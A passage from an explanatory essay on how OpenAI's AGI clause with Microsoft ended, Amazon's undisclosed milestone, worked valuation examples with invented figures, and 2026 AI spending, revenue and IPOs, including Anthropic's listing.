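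The two chief executives' public remarks fitted their companies' interests, since OpenAI would gain from an early finding of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* quotes Altman as saying in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hardly noticed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had dismissed claims of AGI milestones as benchmark hacking, and preferred to wait for the world economy to grow by 10%. Both men may have been sincere, but a court or panel would have had good reason to discount their opinions.

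On 27 February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. The statement, published by OpenAI (2026), did not repeat the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether it still included the $100 billion test.

### Why the clause ended

Two months later, the companies removed the clause. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI would keep paying it the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but with a limit on the total. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft would also stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, which had been 20% of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, according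 to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

GeekWire cites a report that the limit on OpenAI's payments is $38 billion. At $8 billion a year, OpenAI would pay about $37 billion between the announcement and the end of 2030. If its revenue grows at all from the August level, it will probably reach the limit before then, and the arrangement will work much like a fixed debt. Neither company now gains or loses anything under the contract if someone declares AGI.

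The clause may have failed because AGI is too vague, and Reuters made a good case that it was bound to cause trouble. Reuters compared it to catastrophe bonds, in which investors agree to cover an insurer's losses from a disaster in return for regular payments. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what their agreement covered. Later bonds use triggers that are easier to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of biotechnology companies similarly promise extra payments if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date.

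A contract trigger can be clear but still poorly matched to the event the parties care about. A slow storm may flood a city without reaching the wind speed in the contract, and then the insurer gets nothing. The $100 billion test had the same fault, since the number was only loosely tied to what the companies cared about. Drug approval is a better trigger because the approval is itself valuable to the company, which can't sell the drug without it.

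According to The Decoder, however, the immediate reason for the 2026 negotiations was more ordinary: OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft feared that this would breach their agreement. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, points out that OpenAI already had deals with both Amazon and Google, so Microsoft was largely approving what was already happening. She quotes one analyst who thought Microsoft was reducing its dependence on OpenAI and another who thought neither company was clearly in the lead any more. The clause's history shows that two companies can keep a disputed definition in a contract for years, though these two had to renegotiate repeatedly. It is unclear from this history what would have happened if OpenAI had formally declared AGI.

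The clause had been gone for four months when Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026. A year earlier, a formal declaration that a model like Astra was AGI could have started a fight over tens of billions of dollars. Casual remarks evidently did not count as a declaration, since Altman said "we built AGI" while the clause was still in force. His remark also makes it less likely that OpenAI spoke more freely because the claim no longer had legal consequences.

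### Amazon's undisclosed milestone

OpenAI's agreement with Amazon may also include a condition about AGI. In February 2026, Amazon promised to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Shortly before the announcement, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) cited a report that $35 billion of this would depend on an AGI milestone or an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

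Amazon's filings with the US financial regulator confirm only part of this. GeekWire found that Amazon would pay $15 billion by the end of March and could buy the remaining shares at any time. An IPO could force it to buy them, as could a milestone that the published version of the agreement leaves blank. If neither happens by the end of 2028, Amazon's obligation expires.

Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire took as a sign that the milestone is not AGI. The remark doesn't settle the matter, because AGI would have stopped payments under the Microsoft agreement but would trigger one under the reported Amazon agreement.

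If the hidden milestone is AGI, OpenAI has a strong reason to meet the contract's definition early, and Amazon has a reason to read that definition strictly. Amazon's shareholders can't judge how likely the payment is, because they don't know the test. They can at least follow the other trigger, an IPO. OpenAI has postponed its IPO, which also delays any payment the IPO would trigger.

### What a small chance of AGI is worth

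Most investors don't have an AGI clause, but the possibility of AGI can still affect what they are willing to pay. Suppose an investor is considering putting $100 billion into an AI company. All the figures in this example are invented. The stake will be worth $80 billion if the company only sells useful products and $2,000 billion if it builds AGI. If *p* is the chance of AGI, the investor breaks even when

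$$80(1-p) + 2{,}000p = 100$$

The investor breaks even if the chance of AGI is 20 ÷ 1,920, or about 1%. The investor expects to lose $0.8 billion if the chance is exactly 1% and to gain $18.4 billion if it is 2%. Nobody can measure the chance of AGI accurately enough to tell 1% from 2%, so two careful investors could easily reach opposite decisions.

They also need to agree on what AGI means. Suppose it means a model that beats the median adult on a set of mental tests. The chance of reaching AGI might then be 90%, but passing the tests might raise the value of the stake only from $80 billion to $90 billion. The expected value is $89 billion, so the investment loses money on average. Now suppose AGI means a system that can replace most office workers. That might make the stake worth $2,000 billion, but if the chance of reaching it is only 0.5%, the expected value is about $90 billion and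 the investment still loses money on average.

Mixing the two definitions makes the same investment look very attractive. An investor who combines the 90% chance from the first definition with the $2,000 billion from the second gets an expected value of $1,808 billion. Few people would make this mistake openly, but it is easy to make over several conversations. For example, a company reports that it is close to AGI on a set of tests, an analyst describes what AGI would do to the economy, and the investor assumes both mean the same thing by AGI.

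The assumed payoff matters as much as the probability. These variations on the example leave the value from products at $80 billion:

| Invented assumption | Value of the stake with AGI, in today's money | Break-even chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | $2,000 billion | 1.0% |
| AGI takes ten years, and the investor requires a return of 15% a year | $494 billion | 4.8% |
| Rivals build AGI too, and competition removes 90% of the payoff | $200 billion | 16.7% |

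The last row may be the most realistic. In November 2026, models from three companies had near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. If three companies could also sell the same AGI, customers would probably get much of the benefit through lower prices, and investors could be disappointed even if AGI transformed the economy.

If the products alone are worth more than $100 billion, the investor doesn't need AGI. Much of the debate about AI investment in 2026 is over whether companies have reached that point.

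### Spending, revenue and share sales in 2026

The largest technology companies planned more than $700 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Reuters, much of it for AI. Amazon alone planned $200 billion. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of roughly $105 billion, or about 15% of the total planned spending. The comparison is a little unfair, because data centres last for several years and also serve other businesses. Still, it shows how much growth the companies are assuming.

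Anthropic's accounts became public when it prepared to sell shares. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over 12 months. The loss from running the business was $693 million. The net loss was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and similar financing. The value of what Anthropic owed the holders rose as the company's own value rose.

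Those results suggest that people want the products. The larger risk is in Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports a computing bill equal to about eight years of revenue at the August rate. One equipment lease alone costs about $125 billion over five years. In the first half, 80% of revenue came from usage charges, and many customers had made no long-term commitment, so they could leave within months while Anthropic would still have to pay for the computers.

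Anthropic's filing describes its existing products and a much more ambitious goal of deploying millions of copies of Claude that work independently for long periods, a "country of geniuses in a data center". Anyone can check Anthropic's revenue every quarter, but an investor could not use this description to decide in 2028 whether the company had kept its promise, because it includes no threshold for success.

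Investors were enthusiastic about Anthropic's IPO. The company sold its shares at $83 each, above its expected range, and that price valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that this beat the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June.

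By a rough calculation, if Anthropic eventually keeps 25% of its revenue as profit and investors will pay 25 times its yearly profit, it would need $60 billion in yearly profit and $240 billion in yearly revenue to be worth $1.5 trillion. That revenue is less than four times the August rate. It is a lot to expect of a company with an operating loss, but after a year of 14-fold revenue growth, an investor could believe that products will bring in that much without believing in AGI.

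The share price can't show which of these beliefs investors held. A company worth $1.5 trillion from its products has the same price as one worth $1 trillion from its products with a 5% chance of being worth $11 trillion.

OpenAI has disclosed less. It was valued at $852 billion when it filed for an IPO in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). Because the filing is confidential, the public can't compare what OpenAI tells prospective shareholders about AGI with what its executives tell reporters. In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026).

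OpenAI kept seeking private investment, and in September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). That valuation was still 47% above the one in June.

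### Hype, a bubble or real demand

Several critics think the vagueness of AGI helps companies raise money and avoid accountability. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues this in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, treat talk of AGI as part of a sales pitch in their book *The AI Con*. Andreu Belsunces uses the term "deep hype" for promises about a technology so distant and uncertain that ordinary disappointments don't disprove them. A company that promises AGI can always present a bad year as a step toward it, which it couldn't do if it had promised a profit for that year.

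The contracts support the point about accountability. For years, OpenAI and its investors had a definition of AGI that the public learned about only through a leak. The 2019 wording became public in a lawsuit, but the expert panel's criteria never did, and Amazon's milestone is still secret. Even OpenAI's more specific goals can lack a clear definition. The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, plan to "define what that means" only when their automated AI researcher is due, in March 2028.

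There is less evidence that vague promises attract money from large investors. Amazon made 70% of its promised investment conditional or optional. Microsoft agreed on a numerical test. Within three months of Brockman's announcement, OpenAI had lowered its fundraising targets. This is the opposite of what a simple version of the critics' theory predicts, but it doesn't refute them, because OpenAI might have had to lower its targets further without the announcement. Anthropic, whose chief executive dislikes the term AGI, had no trouble selling its shares.

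Ng hopes his test would help prevent a bubble, in which investors keep paying more for something because they expect its price to rise. It might if systems kept failing, but a pass could excite investors more than the result justified, as the headlines about Astra's 99.9% did. Clear definitions have not prevented bubbles in the past. British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s, although it was clear what a railway was. They misjudged how many railways the country needed and how much profit each would make. A test for AGI would not show how many data centres are needed or how much profit each would make.

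The remaining view is that demand for products already justifies the spending. Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence for it. But revenue can also reflect hype if customers buy AI for fear of falling behind. The programmers in METR's study believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, so a willingness to pay doesn't prove that a product works. Some of the demand for data centres also comes from AI companies that are spending their investors' money. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45%, or about $281 billion, of Microsoft's $625 billion in unfilled cloud orders. Amazon invested in OpenAI as OpenAI agreed to spend a further $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years.

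Better evidence could help decide between these views. Researchers could show experienced investors the same business plan with and without a reference to AGI, and compare their offers. They could also check whether AI companies' share prices move more after claims about AGI or after reports of revenue, which is now possible for Anthropic. If hype is driving investment, claims about AGI should raise share prices even when sales disappoint.

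A test of demand for the products would measure how many customers still pay after a year, how much profit they bring in after the cost of computing, and how much of those customers' money comes from AI investors. It would also help to know how companies divide their computers between serving customers and training new models. A company that needs most of its computers for paying customers has a fairly ordinary reason to buy more, while one that uses most of them for training is asking investors to bet on what its next model will do. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but that total alone doesn't show how much went to each use.

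### What investors in products may neglect

An investor who counted only product revenue would have turned OpenAI down in 2019, since it had no significant product and said that building one would be a distraction. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and by October 2025 its stake was worth about $135 billion. Nadella told the court in the Musk trial that the return could just as easily have been zero, and people rarely hear about the laboratories that returned nothing to their investors.

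A more cautious approach is to fund the research in stages, each with a result that both sides can check. Biotechnology investors do this when they pay for one clinical trial at a time. The test at each stage need not involve revenue. For example, an AI laboratory could promise that its next model will pass Ng's test on a job that an outside judge chooses. Investors could then support work that has no market yet without having to agree on the meaning of AGI.

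Revenue also doesn't measure harm to people who aren't customers. Anthropic warned in its filing that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with autonomous systems, and that the damage from a severe AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. Suppose the hypothetical $100 billion investment also had a 1% chance of causing $5,000 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $50 billion, but shareholders can't normally lose more than they put in, so they would leave most of it out of their calculations. Investors betting on AGI overlook the same harm, and they have more reason to worry about it if they are right about how powerful the technology will be.
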